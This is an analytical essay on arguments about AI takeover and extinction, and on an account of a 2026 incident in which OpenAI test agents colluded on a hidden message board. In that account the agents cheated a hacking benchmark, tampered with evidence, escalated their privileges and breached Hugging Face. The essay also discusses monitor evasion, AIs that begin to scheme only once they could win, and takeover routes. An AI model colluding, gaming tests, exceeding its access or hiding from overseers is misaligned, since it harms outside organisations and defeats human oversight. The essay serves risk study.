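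Events since 2022 have supported parts of this reply. AI agents have found effective repairs for some alignment failures, but only ones that people could define and measure. If METR is right that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled, largely because of AI, we may have reached the point at which Christiano expected AI to greatly speed up alignment research. Yet he now considers a takeover possible within a year and wants a pause, which is consistent with his 2022 view because he always thought institutions were the harder part.

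### Does "one shot" require a sudden leap?

In her review for Asterisk, Clara Collier argues that *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* depends on a sudden leap that Yudkowsky and Soares hardly defend. They write that humanity gets only one shot at the real test. Collier thinks this assumes that present AI is so different from superintelligence that studying it can't teach us anything. She concludes that people will have more than one shot if progress is continuous, even if it is relatively fast.

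Collier has some evidence that AI progress is continuous. Yudkowsky once predicted that AI would pass almost instantly from the intelligence of a village idiot to that of Einstein, but it has spent plenty of time in between. Developers have also corrected some alarming behaviour. "Sydney", a persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, became notorious for its jealous outbursts at a journalist, and such open hostility is now very rare. Collier agrees that the same techniques may fail on much more capable systems, but she faults the book for citing the bad behaviour without mentioning that fixes exist. Yudkowsky told her that his arguments don't depend on a fast transition. She replies that without one it is very hard to believe that doom is certain or that every attempt to prevent it must fail.

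Max Harms of MIRI answered an earlier version of the review in *Contra Collier on IABIED*. He compares superintelligence to an asteroid detected so late that there is time for only one attempt to deflect it. Experience with other spacecraft would help, but it wouldn't provide a second attempt. Superintelligence likewise allows only one attempt because failure would be global, lethal and irreversible, however familiar the technology is. If a weaker AI tried to take over and failed, developers might learn something useful, but they still wouldn't have dealt with an AI strong enough to succeed.

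Harms thinks present research has some value. He compares it to fighting weak enemies in a role-playing game to prepare for a powerful one, and he wants progress to be slow partly so that researchers have time for this. He also rejects the idea that MIRI expects no warnings. He thinks developers already see "a steady trickle of red flags", but none blatant enough to make most of them change course.

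Harms is right that gradual progress doesn't remove the final test, but having only one attempt doesn't make failure likely. A student pilot's first solo flight is also a single attempt at which a mistake can be fatal, and nearly all students survive it because their lessons were so similar to it. The risk with AI depends on how closely the last safe AI resembles the first dangerous one, so Collier's evidence of continuity is directly relevant.

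AI systems might suddenly change their behaviour even if their abilities grew steadily. Harms thinks systems that can't take over the world may not scheme, because scheming wouldn't get them what they want, and that the first one able to take over might be the first to scheme seriously. He says this is a hard call and could go either way. The book makes a similar point when it imagines thousands of superhuman AIs all waiting for the day when a revolt would succeed. That could happen even if progress were as smooth as Collier suggests. Nobody has yet been able to observe whether an AI behaves differently once it could win, so her objection weakens the case for near-certain doom but doesn't remove the danger.

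### Irrelevant or insufficient

According to Harms, Yudkowsky thinks present safety work is relevant but insufficient. Rob Bensinger of MIRI made the same distinction in his reply to William MacAskill's critical review of the book.

MacAskill accepted the correction but thought it left the main question open. He asked how anybody could be so confident that all the work people might do before superintelligence would be insufficient. That work would include research by AI systems of roughly human ability, keeping untrustworthy systems under control to gain time, and making deals with misaligned systems. Anyone who believes that only a worldwide moratorium would make a meaningful difference must think that none of this helps much, even in combination. One commenter asked why anybody should be confident that such work would be enough.

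Bensinger argued that the hopeful view depends on several assumptions, and that it would be hard to be more than 90% confident that all of them are true, which leaves at least a 10% chance of ruin. MacAskill had no need to deny this, since he already considered the risk of takeover enormously important. He replied that the book argues for something much stronger than a 10% chance of ruin, and that he knew of nobody who both put the chance at about 10% and thought only a global moratorium could reduce it.

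The two sides were closer than they first appeared. Bensinger had thought MacAskill was fairly content with how AI companies were behaving, but after talking to Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, he admitted he had been overconfident about this. He concluded that MacAskill seemed to agree with most of what MIRI cares about, including that a slowdown could be good in principle. Shlegeris replied that the book still emphasised a much stronger claim, which he and MacAskill believe it does not justify.

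High confidence that present work is insufficient would require evidence of an obstacle that defeats every available method, or a record of methods failing as systems improve. MIRI relies heavily on its own unsuccessful attempts, which Christiano considers weak evidence. High confidence that present work is sufficient would require researchers to correctly predict, several times in a row, which methods will still work after a large increase in ability. Nobody has done that either. Even a moderate chance that present work will fail justifies great caution, but it doesn't show that everything short of a moratorium is futile.

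### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for other developers. According to Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack*, the agents were working on ExploitGym, a test of how well AI can carry out cyberattacks in a controlled setting. They ran on several OpenAI models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one. OpenAI had made the models less likely to refuse cyberattack tasks for the test.

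METR and Redwood Research investigated with access to limited records for six days. CBS News' *The OpenAI-Hugging Face hack was just the beginning, experts say* reports that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep separate, exchanged more than 70,000 messages on a secret message board. Some had tasks impossible to complete honestly and used the board to find ways to cheat. About 700 took part in the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test's scoring system worked, rather than to steal the answers.

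The agents also cooperated in ways that didn't improve their own scores. They wrote about a "collective" and sometimes pressed one another to accept "permadeath" for its sake, even if that meant failing at their own tasks. Leech and Fraser (2026), in *Two Reports on the OpenAI-Hugging Face Attack*, describe a merit-based hierarchy and extensive evidence tampering. The agents treated the board as an authority, apparently equal to their developers' instructions. Within four hours, the agents using it had a cheat that worked on the whole test.

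Agents had been using the board since May. Leech and Fraser write that OpenAI repeatedly failed to detect what was happening over two months, although the agents were on its own computers and wrote in English or something close to it. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion before OpenAI worked out that its own models were responsible.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, had expected something much smaller. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026), she recalls assuming that a few agents had broken out separately, or that one agent had created several others. She lists this among five things she got badly wrong.

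The attack was one of several incidents. OpenAI's report describes a separate one in which agents gave themselves greater privileges and attacked the company's internal networks more than once. METR and Redwood didn't assess it because their records didn't cover that period. Other researchers found about 18,000 messages between OpenAI agents on an obscure German wiki, where the agents had also pretended to be one of its administrators. In the days after the attack became public, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had also accessed outside networks during internal tests. Anthropic's models had breached three organisations in tests that the company had set up wrongly. According to CBS News, the incidents at Anthropic and Meta seemed smaller than OpenAI's.

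### What kind of warning was it?

Muncaster (2026), in *OpenAI: Hugging Face Incident a "Warning Shot" to the World*, reports that OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". Cotra also calls the attack a major warning shot, and thinks it might be the last one we get.

Some people think the attack vindicates Yudkowsky. Liron Shapira, who hosts the podcast *Doom Debates*, says in *OpenAI's BOMBSHELL Hack* (2026) that the failures Yudkowsky predicted years ago are now happening in real systems. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety company Apollo Research, draws a narrower conclusion. He told CBS News that the attack is clear evidence that the world doesn't know how to build such agents safely, and that more powerful ones will arrive soon.

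Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, rejects the language of "rogue" AI and "loss of human control". In comments quoted by Common Dreams, she argues that people are mistaking a badly designed reward for autonomy, on a task OpenAI assigned the AI and gave it the access to carry out. OpenAI did ask the models to score well on a hacking test, and nothing in the published findings shows a long-term plan against humanity. But OpenAI didn't ask them to attack another company or conceal the evidence. A badly designed reward is also one of the causes of misalignment, rather than an alternative to it. The agents also sought access and resources that would help them achieve an otherwise harmless aim, which is instrumental convergence on a small scale.

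The attack supports Christiano's claim that people can learn from failures before the critical try. It was a serious failure in systems far too weak to kill everyone, and it left tens of thousands of readable messages for investigators to study. The agents acted before they were strong enough to win. Leech and Fraser think the agents' determination to hide their cheating is a strong argument for making deals with AI systems, one of the measures MacAskill had said might help.

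Yudkowsky's expectation that AI systems would cooperate against human controls looks more plausible than it did in 2022. The agents cooperated by exchanging ordinary messages, without the sophisticated reasoning about code that Christiano had doubted. Developers who rely on AI systems to watch each other now have to take collusion seriously, although this case didn't test Christiano's proposal to train some models to criticise others. The two months of missed signs are also worrying, because we only know about the failures that somebody eventually found, and agents that were better at destroying evidence would be caught less often.

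That delay is probably the worst part of the incident for anyone relying on second chances. Bentham's Bulldog gave a 60% chance that people would catch dangerous AI and shut it down in time if the earlier safeguards failed. OpenAI learned of the attack from the victim, even though the company's agents were neither quiet nor superhumanly careful. One incident isn't enough to determine the right percentage, but it makes 60% harder to defend unless monitoring improves a lot.

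### What the companies did next

Less than two months after the attack became public, OpenAI and Anthropic were both releasing their most advanced models. In September, another of OpenAI's research models gained limited internet access, and the company paused training of its most capable systems. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI barred internet access during training and used teams of AI agents to look for weaknesses in its defences. The agents found some previously unknown weaknesses, which OpenAI says it fixed. It resumed training on 1 October, so the pause lasted a few weeks at most.

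This is close to the process Christiano and Collier have in mind, in which a failure leads to an investigation and then to better safeguards. It also used AI to make AI safer. But the same company that had missed the earlier signs decided for itself, and quickly, that its repairs were good enough.

Outside evaluators now have a larger role. Anthropic brought in METR to help it understand what had gone wrong in its own tests. On 22 October, METR and Redwood published the results of a pilot review at OpenAI from earlier in the year. The review had found several new weaknesses in the company's internal systems, including one that could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had since patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

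OpenAI is still reviewing what its agents did. By 23 October it had informed more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity connected with them.

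## Whether a hostile AI could and would kill everyone

If people miss the warnings and lose control of an AI with the wrong goals, it could still cause human extinction only under two conditions. It would need the means to kill eight billion people spread across every continent, and its goals would have to lead it to do so, deliberately or as a side effect. Yudkowsky and Soares are confident that both conditions would be met. Many people who share their fear of a takeover are much less sure that everyone would then die.

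### RAND's search for a way to do it

In May 2025 the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist, worked on it with an engineer and a mathematician. Their starting hypothesis was that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed. Vermeer explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that the team asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try. A collapse of civilisation with survivors didn't count as extinction.

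The team examined three threats, beginning with nuclear war. Nine countries have a little over 12,000 nuclear warheads. Even if an AI launched them all, the team expected some people to survive the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter. The fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all the world's farmland. People in the forum discussion *Nuclear war is unlikely to cause human extinction* broadly agree about present arsenals, but one notes that the world had more than 70,000 warheads during the Cold War and might again.

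The team found engineered disease harder to dismiss. They couldn't determine whether it was likely to cause extinction, but they couldn't rule it out. The main obstacle is that some communities would isolate themselves as soon as they understood what was happening, and an AI would have to kill them some other way.

Deliberate climate change came closest to refuting the hypothesis. Carbon dioxide alone wouldn't be enough, since people could move towards the poles. But Vermeer writes that a few hundred megatons of much stronger greenhouse gases, less than the mass of plastic people make in a year, could leave nowhere on Earth habitable. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the report's judgement that this is "a true extinction threat", though the team found it unclear what AI would contribute.

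According to RAND, an AI would need four things to carry out any of these plans:

1. the objective of causing human extinction
2. control over the relevant physical systems, such as weapons or chemical plants
3. the ability to persuade or deceive people, and to avoid detection for long enough
4. the ability to keep running without human maintainers.

An AI that lacked any one of them would fail. The fourth is a serious constraint at present, because a pandemic that killed the people who run power stations would soon shut down the AI too. But Vermeer thinks somebody could plausibly build an AI with all four, perhaps without meaning to. He started with a very different hypothesis, but concludes that it is "not absurd" to say AI could kill us all.

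### The last 800,000 people

The disease case shows how much harder extinction is than catastrophe. If a disease kills 99.99% of 8 billion people, the number of survivors is

**8,000,000,000 × 0.0001 = 800,000**

Vermeer thinks a few thousand people could eventually revive the species. The forecasting tournament described earlier defined extinction as a population below 5,000, and a disease would have to kill about 99.99994% of humanity to meet that definition.

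| Share of people killed | Survivors out of 8 billion |
|---|---|
| 10% | 7.2 billion |
| 99% | 80 million |
| 99.99% | 800,000 |
| 99.9999% | 8,000 |
| 99.99999% | 800 |

The first row already meets the tournament's definition of a global catastrophe. The last survivors would also be the hardest to kill, because many would have survived through isolation or natural resistance.

However, 800,000 survivors might be less secure than they sound. If they were spread evenly, a city of a million would have 100 people left, with no working hospitals or power grid. RAND's team acknowledges that a much smaller population would be more vulnerable to the next disaster. It also points out that an attacker might combine several methods, none of which would have to kill everyone by itself.

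### Taking control first

The Existential Risk Observatory thinks RAND examined the wrong sequence of events. Its article *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* argues that conquerors rarely win by killing all their opponents. The Netherlands, with a population of 9 million, surrendered in 1940 after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam. The article argues that an AI could gain control in a similar way and then cause extinction "by any means and over any timespan". A comment below the article adds that the AI would have billions of years to do so.

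The Dutch example leaves out the army that had already invaded the country, and an AI would need an equally credible threat. A critic in the discussion also objects that the Observatory changed the subject from methods of extinction, which RAND chose to study, to loss of control. That is a fair defence of the study, but it also means that RAND's findings apply mainly to an AI that attacks while people can still resist.

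Once in control, an AI could acquire the rest of what RAND says it needs. It would no longer have to hide, and it could build robots to maintain its power stations before it harmed anyone. Both Sable and the AI in the "race" ending of *AI 2027* keep humanity alive until machines can replace human labour.

Such an AI might not need to aim for extinction to cause it. RAND's team, however, wrote that extinction was implausible in its three cases unless somebody intended it. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) distinguishes five ways in which AI could lead to the death of all or almost all humans. Four involve intentional killing, by a state, another institution, an individual or the AI itself, and in the fifth nobody intends it.

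Waste heat is an example of the fifth. People use about a ten-thousandth as much energy as Earth receives from the sun. If an AI's industry started at that level and doubled its energy use every year, after thirteen years its waste heat would nearly equal the energy Earth receives from the sun, and Earth's average temperature would rise by more than 50°C. The AI would only have to keep expanding and not care about the effect on us.

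The Observatory's reply therefore makes it much more plausible that an AI *could* kill everyone, provided it can first take and keep control.

### Options that nobody can list

The Observatory also asks why a superintelligence would limit itself to three methods that RAND's analysts happened to think of. Yudkowsky has long argued similarly. In the *Transcript* of a Q&A session with the podcast Bankless, he says that something that thought much faster and better than people could invent technology they don't have, and that the internet already gives it access to enough people and devices to get that technology built. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) reports that people with this view think nobody can predict exactly what an escaped superintelligence would do. Yudkowsky compares it to playing chess against Stockfish, whose next move we can't predict even though we can be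 sure it will win.

It is hard to see what could refute Yudkowsky's claim. One good scenario could have refuted RAND's hypothesis, but no number of failed scenarios would count against Yudkowsky's, because the AI might always use a method that none of them covered. His claim could still be true, but it can't support near-certainty by itself. We are sure that Stockfish will win because it has played countless games under fixed rules, and there is no such record of superintelligences fighting humanity. Intelligence also doesn't guarantee victory in every game, since even a perfect player can't force a win at noughts and crosses.

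Parts of the claim are testable, though. If Yudkowsky is right, AI systems should increasingly find routes that their testers overlooked. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024), he describes a test in which OpenAI's model o1 was supposed to hack into a program that had failed to start. The model found a flaw in the test's setup, started a new copy of the program and made it output the answer. The attack on Hugging Face surprised experts on a much larger scale.

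Both cases involve software, where an AI can easily try thousands of ideas. A new weapon or a new kind of factory would need materials and physical experiments, and nobody knows to what extent better thinking could replace those. If AI produced a series of physical inventions that experts had thought were decades away, that would be stronger evidence for Yudkowsky's view than any hacking test.

Yudkowsky may not need to assume unknown technology. RAND's climate case would be a better lower bound than his nanotechnology story, since it requires only known physics and an industry smaller than the plastics industry. An AI would struggle to build that industry while it still had to hide from people, but not if it governed them.

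### Reasons to kill

Most people who hear this argument ask why an AI would bother to kill everyone. One of the Bankless hosts asked Yudkowsky why an AI couldn't leave Earth for somewhere more interesting. Soares answers in *But why would the AI kill us?* for the case of an AI that is completely indifferent to people.

Such an AI could use the resources we depend on, including the energy in living things. Soares recalls, though he hasn't checked the figure in years, that burning a square metre of the biosphere yields about ten times as much energy as collecting the sunlight that falls on it in a day. More energy would let the AI spread sooner and reach galaxies that would otherwise drift out of range as the universe expands. The far greater supply of energy elsewhere wouldn't protect us, because the AI could take both.

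An AI could also kill us without touching the Earth. If it surrounded the sun with solar collectors (a Dyson sphere), the Earth would freeze.

Finally, the AI might want to stop people from building a rival. Soares thinks killing people would be easier than monitoring them forever. A commenter disagrees, arguing that even several superintelligent guards for every person would use few resources compared with keeping the person alive.

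*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) puts the resource argument into an equation. A misaligned AI controls the whole economy, and its stock of capital, *K*, changes according to

**K̇ = Y − C† − δK**

Here *Y* is total output, *C†* is what the AI consumes, and *δK* is the capital that wears out. The AI divides output between its own consumption and reinvestment, leaving no food for people. In the model, everyone dies as soon as the AI takes over, although it bears them no ill will. But this result follows from the assumption that the AI gives human survival a weight of exactly zero.

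### Trade, threats and horses

People might still survive if they had something to offer the AI. Economists have known since David Ricardo that two countries can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at producing everything. In Yudkowsky's example, Freedonia takes 6 hours to make 10 hot dogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns, while Sylvania takes 10 hours to make either batch. Each country wants 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Working alone, Freedonia needs 26 hours and Sylvania needs 50. If Freedonia makes all 60 buns and 15 hot dogs, and Sylvania makes the other 45 hot dogs, Freedonia needs only 25 hours and Sylvania only 45.

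Freedonia saves one hour by trading. But its own workers could have made Sylvania's 45 hot dogs in 27 hours, so it would gain much more if it could seize Sylvania's land and settle its own people there. Ricardo's law shows that trade is better than isolation, not that it is better than conquest, and it assumes that everyone goes on existing. Horses could still pull carts after the car arrived, but their work was often worth less than their hay, and their numbers fell dramatically.

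*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) argues, more hopefully, that misalignment and a vast difference in strength do not guarantee catastrophe, and it looks for the conditions in which people survive. In the best case, people can impose credible sanctions on the AI. If it is too powerful for that, it may still have to compete with rival AIs for what people produce. If it has no rivals, it may have a long-term stake in humanity's future, as a farmer has in a herd. In the worst case, the AI has none of these reasons for restraint.

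Deterrence and trade could do a great deal to protect people while AI still depends on human labour, and they might make an early attack unwise for the AI. They look much weaker once machines can do everything people do at lower cost. From then on, people would survive only if the AI, or somebody it had to deal with, wanted them to.

Soares accepts that we keep horses because some people enjoy having them around, and he agrees that an AI that cared about us in this way wouldn't kill us. But he thinks cows survive because we can't turn their parts into something more useful than a cow, and that their numbers could collapse if laboratories learn to grow meat cheaply.

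### How much it would cost to spare us

Yudkowsky calculates that the Earth receives about 0.45 billionths of the sun's light. An AI that surrounded the sun with solar collectors (a Dyson sphere) but left a gap for us would give up that fraction of the sun's energy. The same fraction of Bernard Arnault's fortune, which Yudkowsky puts at $170 billion, is $77. Yudkowsky argues that Arnault won't give $77 to a cause that doesn't interest him just because he can easily afford it.

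Paul Christiano draws the opposite conclusion in a reply to Soares. He estimates that killing humanity would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth of its eventual resources, mostly because it could expand perhaps a month sooner if it didn't have to keep the Earth livable. With so little to gain, even a trivial preference about people would decide whether the AI killed them. A trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year, and societies spend far more than that on preserving the environment, treating fictional characters well, and respecting gods that most people don't believe in.

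The model in *The Economics of p(doom)* can illustrate how sensitive the outcome is to whether the AI values human consumption at all. Suppose the AI gives human consumption a weight of one billionth instead of zero, and its satisfaction from each good rises with the logarithm of the amount. It would then devote a billionth of its consumption to people. If it used the sun's entire output, that share would be about twice the energy Earth receives from the sun now.

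The crucial question about motive is whether a misaligned AI would care about us at all. Soares thinks making an AI care even a tiny bit is almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem. Christiano thinks preferences form messily, so there are many ways an AI could come to care slightly about the civilisation that created it. He could understand someone putting the chance that it wouldn't care at 50%, but not at 90%. He adds that weak preferences could also work against us, since an AI might slightly dislike people or want the Earth in particular for a data centre.

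Soares conceded more in his reply than his post suggests. He said he hadn't thought much about the subject and considered it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about "something kinda like humans". But he expects such an AI to replace us with a version it likes better, much as a person who loved nature might redesign it to remove wild animals' suffering.

The argument that a superintelligence would kill everyone is stronger if it doesn't assume the AI would be indifferent to people. MIRI itself maintains that training produces a messy mixture of drives, and because AI systems learn largely from human writing and human approval, at least some of those drives would probably involve people. But a superintelligence might be able to satisfy them without keeping any actual people, for instance with simulated users who constantly praised it. Nobody has evidence about whether an AI that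 intelligent would keep real people or use substitutes.

### Greenblatt's estimate

In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research expects that if misaligned AI seized effectively all power, about half of the people alive at the time would die. He puts the chance of literal human extinction in that case at about 25%. He calls these "pretty low-effort notes" on a very speculative topic, so the structure of his estimate is more useful than the figures.

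Industrial expansion contributes the most. Greenblatt gives an 85% chance that the AI is at least slightly motivated to keep people alive. It might care about them a little, or expect some other party to reward it for sparing them. That party could be an alien civilisation it meets later, or one it can never contact but whose choices it can predict. An exchange with a civilisation it can't contact is called acausal trade.

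He then allows a 20% chance that a slight motivation isn't enough. The AI might be so impatient that a month's delay seemed very expensive, several AIs might be in a race that none could afford to slow down, or saving us might remain a tiny priority that the AI never got round to. This gives

**0.85 × 0.80 ≈ 0.7**

as the chance that a slight motivation exists and suffices. Greenblatt raises the chance of survival a little, because the AI might care about people a lot or might not want to expand quickly. He ends up with a 25% chance that industry kills a large share of humanity, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone.

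The takeover itself could also be deadly. An AI that was only just strong enough to win might kill people to improve its odds, and failed attempts by other AIs could kill many more. If industry doesn't cause extinction, Greenblatt expects the struggle for power to kill about a quarter of humanity on average, with a 5% chance of killing everyone. He gives a further 4% to an AI that actively wants people dead. Together these come to roughly 25%. In the other 75% of cases he expects about 35% of people to die, so the total expected share is

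**0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 ≈ 0.51**

Christiano also estimates about 50%, in his case for the chance that a takeover kills billions, but he worries more about conflict. He thinks people are most likely to die because rival AIs are at war and have to grab resources quickly. A delay of a few days could lose a war, though it would otherwise hardly matter to a civilisation with billions of years ahead of it.

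A reader of Greenblatt's notes accepts much of his reasoning but gives only a 10–15% chance that the AI would care about us even slightly. The reader argues that a lot has to go right in training for an AI to really care about people, and that if it had, the AI probably wouldn't have taken over. If we replace Greenblatt's 85% with the reader's figure and change nothing else, industry would kill most people in nearly 90% of takeovers. Most of the gap between Greenblatt and MIRI could therefore come from their estimates of this one probability, which nobody knows how to measure.

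### Separate probabilities

A takeover and an extinction need separate estimates. Leaving aside other ways in which AI could cause extinction, the two are related by

**P(extinction) = P(takeover) × P(extinction if there is a takeover)**

Someone who puts the chance of an AI takeover at 40% and accepts Greenblatt's 25% chance that a takeover would kill everyone should put the chance of extinction at 10%. Someone who also puts takeover at 40%, but thinks it would be 95% likely to kill everyone, should put extinction at 38%. Their extinction estimates differ almost fourfold even though they agree on the chance of takeover. A single figure for "doom" can hide this difference because people use the word for both takeover and extinction, as Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes.

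The time limit also matters. Greenblatt counts only deaths within 300 years of the takeover, while the Existential Risk Observatory allows for billions of years. If an AI ruled for more than 300 years before killing everyone, the Observatory would count that as extinction caused by AI, but Greenblatt would not. A forecast that stopped at 2100 would also exclude it.

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), Joe Carlsmith treats as a separate premise the claim that permanently and unintentionally disempowering nearly all humans would be an existential catastrophe. He acknowledges that an optimist could reject this premise, for example by arguing that all sufficiently intelligent minds converge on good objectives and would create a good future without us in charge.

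Greenblatt doubts that moderate disagreements about the death toll should change what anyone does, since a takeover would be terrible in any case. Christiano considers the chance of billions of deaths unacceptable whether it is 10%, 50% or 90%. But another commenter on Soares's post argues that most people care much more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies. The commenter says it would be misleading to tell people that death is nearly certain if it isn't, just as climate activists shouldn't claim that missing the next emissions target will kill everyone. Soares disagrees because he thinks every plausible future after such a takeover involves something he would call death, even if the AI keeps copies of our minds.

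## Catastrophes that need no hostile superintelligence

AI could contribute to a disaster without dangerous aims of its own. People might use it as a weapon, trust it to run something it can't run safely, or gradually hand it so many decisions that they can no longer take them back.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is the nearest thing to an official list of these dangers. More than 100 experts contributed, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel. The contributors include Kasirzadeh, who thinks smaller harms could add up to an existential catastrophe, and Sayash Kapoor, who thinks AI is a normal technology. The report divides the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malicious use includes fraud, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical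 weapons. Systemic risks come from the widespread use of AI, and include its effects on jobs and on people's ability to make their own choices.

Bengio and colleagues group risks by cause, so a risk's category doesn't show how severe it could become. They list loss of control, the risk closest to Yudkowsky's concern, under malfunctions, alongside chatbots that make things up. They define loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. Yudkowsky could accept this placement, since he also thinks a takeover would begin with an engineering failure.

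Bengio and colleagues judged that the AI systems of the time couldn't cause a loss of control, though those systems were improving in relevant ways. Their evidence predates December 2025, so it doesn't cover the attack on Hugging Face. The agents in that attack escaped their developer's control, but people regained it, so the incident doesn't meet the definition of loss of control.

### Biological weapons

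The usual worry is that someone who wants to cause a pandemic but lacks the training could follow an AI's instructions to make a dangerous pathogen and release it, and that health services would fail to contain the outbreak. AI would mainly increase the number of people who could try.

Researchers have good evidence only for the beginning of this chain. AI systems can give expert-level laboratory instructions. In 2025 several developers released new models with extra safeguards as a precaution, because they couldn't rule out that the models would help novices develop such weapons. They hadn't shown that the models would provide this help.

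AI substantially helps novices with biology tasks done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that access to AI raised novices' accuracy on a set of biology tests from about 5% to over 17%. Novices with AI often scored close to or above the level of human experts. The exception was a test with long written answers, on which novices with and without AI did about equally well.

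*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such help carries over to a physical laboratory. The researchers randomly divided 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, into two groups. Both groups could use the internet, and one could also use the leading models of mid-2025 from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. For eight weeks the participants worked without human guidance on tasks that model the work of producing a virus.

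Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference could easily be chance, but so few people succeeded that the trial also can't rule out a sizeable effect. The 95% confidence interval for the success rate with AI runs from about a quarter of the rate without it to 2.6 times that rate.

After the trial, Hong and colleagues combined the results of all the tasks and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further through the tasks they didn't finish. However, the models often gave wrong technical details, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, the people with AI came to think it was helping them less, while those without it became more convinced that it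 would have helped.

The trial is good evidence that chatbots had not made this work easy for amateurs by the summer of 2025. We can't infer much from it about today's models, which are more than a year newer, or about people who already have scientific training. It also shows that a chatbot's test scores are a poor guide to what a novice can do with it in the lab. The later links are even harder to study. Bengio and colleagues find it difficult to assess how much the need for materials and equipment still limits attackers.

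### Cyberattacks

More of the steps that could lead to this kind of catastrophe can already be observed. AI systems can find flaws in software and write code that exploits them, and criminals and groups associated with governments already use them for this. In one competition that Bengio and colleagues cite, an AI agent identified 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software.

To kill large numbers of people, an attacker would have to do more than break into computers. They would have to disable something people need to survive, such as electricity or water, across a wide area and keep engineers from restoring it quickly. Defenders can use the same models to find and repair flaws first, and Bengio and colleagues consider it uncertain which side will benefit more. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, give attackers one clear advantage, because developers can't recall them after release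 and users can remove their safeguards more easily.

### Accidents in critical systems

Kasirzadeh describes how a minor fault can grow in a network of connected systems without anyone intending harm. The fault spreads to whatever depends on the faulty part, and it gets worse if other systems act on the bad output and pass on larger errors. Beyond some point, the network can't recover by itself. Similar failures have happened without advanced AI. A small trading error can set off a chain of automated responses in a financial market, and one failed power station can bring down much of an electrical grid.

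AI could make such failures larger by making them happen together. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* warns that errors may no longer stay isolated if essential institutions rely on the same models. Suppose that a country's power grid, its banks and its hospitals each have a 10% chance of failing in a crisis. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is

**0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001**

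or 0.1%. If all three depend on one model and fail whenever it does, the chance is 10%, a hundred times higher, even though none of them has become less reliable.

People normally catch some of these errors, but they may catch fewer as they come to rely on machines. Early evidence suggests that AI encourages automation bias, the tendency to trust a system's output without checking it properly. AI agents make this worse because they can act before anyone checks what they are doing. Developers can reduce the failure rate, but Bengio and colleagues say it is still too high for many high-stakes settings.

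Faulty AI and over-trusting users are well documented, but a worldwide disaster caused by them is an extrapolation. People would have a better chance of recovering from such an accident than from an attack by a hostile AI, which could hide or adapt when engineers tried to repair the damage.

### Military escalation

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that military leaders who compare human-controlled weapons with automated ones will inevitably decide to replace the humans, because machines are faster and may be cheaper. Each side then has a reason to automate because the other might. As operations become faster and more complicated, human oversight becomes impractical, even if rules require it.

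Automated military systems could turn a mistake into a war before anyone has time to question it. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported that American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged that it was a false alarm. An automated system might have followed its instructions and launched a retaliatory strike. If American defences had been automated too, they would have responded to a real attack, and two systems working as designed could have started a nuclear war.

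There is plenty of evidence of pressure to automate. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, notes that China is putting vast resources into AI research, partly for military purposes, and that the American government sees AI as a way to stay militarily dominant. The rest of the chain is more speculative. Governments have strong reasons to keep control of their own nuclear weapons, and automation might sometimes prevent a war by giving leaders better information. But escalation doesn't require superintelligence, because even a poor AI system could cause it if used in the wrong place.

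### Seizing power with AI

Even totalitarian states need people to staff their security forces, as Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) point out in *Gradual Disempowerment*. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and an army can overthrow a government that mistreats the people its soldiers come from. Reliably obedient machines would remove this limit on rulers. Whoever controlled enough of them could seize and hold a country with far fewer supporters than past dictators needed.

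Better alignment wouldn't necessarily prevent a coup. An AI that faithfully did what its operators wanted would carry one out for them if they asked, unless its makers had trained it to refuse. The better ending of *AI 2027* comes close to this scenario.

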